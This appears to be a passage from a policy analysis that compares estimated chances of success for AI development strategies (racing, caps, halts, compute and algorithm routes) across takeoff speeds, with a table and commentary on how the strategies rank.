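| Uniform cap | 68% | 64% | 35% (P) | 28% | 23% | 14% |
| Full halt | 68–70% | 64–65% | 35–50% | 28–35% | 23–43% | 14–24% |
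| Racing | 60% | 60% | 20% (P) | 20% (P) | 5% | 5% |

The lower figures for the algorithm route include the ten-point penalty for leaks. By the co-author's odds, a uniform cap removes three-eighths of the danger of racing if it lasts. The table uses the same fraction for the other takeoff cases. The lower figure for the halt assumes that it does no better than a uniform cap while it lasts, and the upper figure assumes that it does as well as the algorithm route without leaks.

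The compute route's 50% in the one-year case is close to what the published odds imply. Plan A's overall chance of success would be 58% if a breakdown of the deal were no worse than racing, and 48% if every breakdown ended in disaster. Both figures are based on a 95% chance of success if the deal lasts.

The columns are useful only for comparing strategies. They can't show whether a long hold is better than a short one, because they leave out the benefit of the extra safety research a long hold allows. The figures for the few-week case also assume that investigators usually find covert projects early. If a covert project overtook the agreement half the time, the compute route's chance over a short hold would fall from 46% to about 25%, which is still five times the chance for racing.

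Racing comes last in both of the faster cases, however long the hold is. Large changes in the inputs don't alter this, because racing starts from such a low chance of success. Racing becomes competitive only in the slow case, where it equals the compute route with a short hold and beats it with a long one. It still ranks below the strategies that add no chips, although their lead shrinks to between four and five points with a long hold.

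The order of the compute and algorithm routes depends on the assumptions. The algorithm route leads in the slow case, and also in the one-year case if the hold is long. If the hold is short, the compute route ties or leads by up to five points in the one-year case, and leads by three to eight points in the few-week case. In the one-year case, the full halt could rank above or below the compute route, depending on how much AI help is worth.

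Wrongly choosing the compute route can lose more points than wrongly choosing the algorithm route. At worst, the algorithm route falls about eight points behind the compute route, in the few-week case with a short hold. The compute route falls 20 points behind in the slow case with a long hold. A government that couldn't tell which case it was in might therefore choose the algorithm route, even if it thought the compute route slightly more likely to be best. But if governments could destroy the extra chips after half of all breakdowns, the compute route's largest shortfall would drop to about nine points, roughly the same as the algorithm route's.
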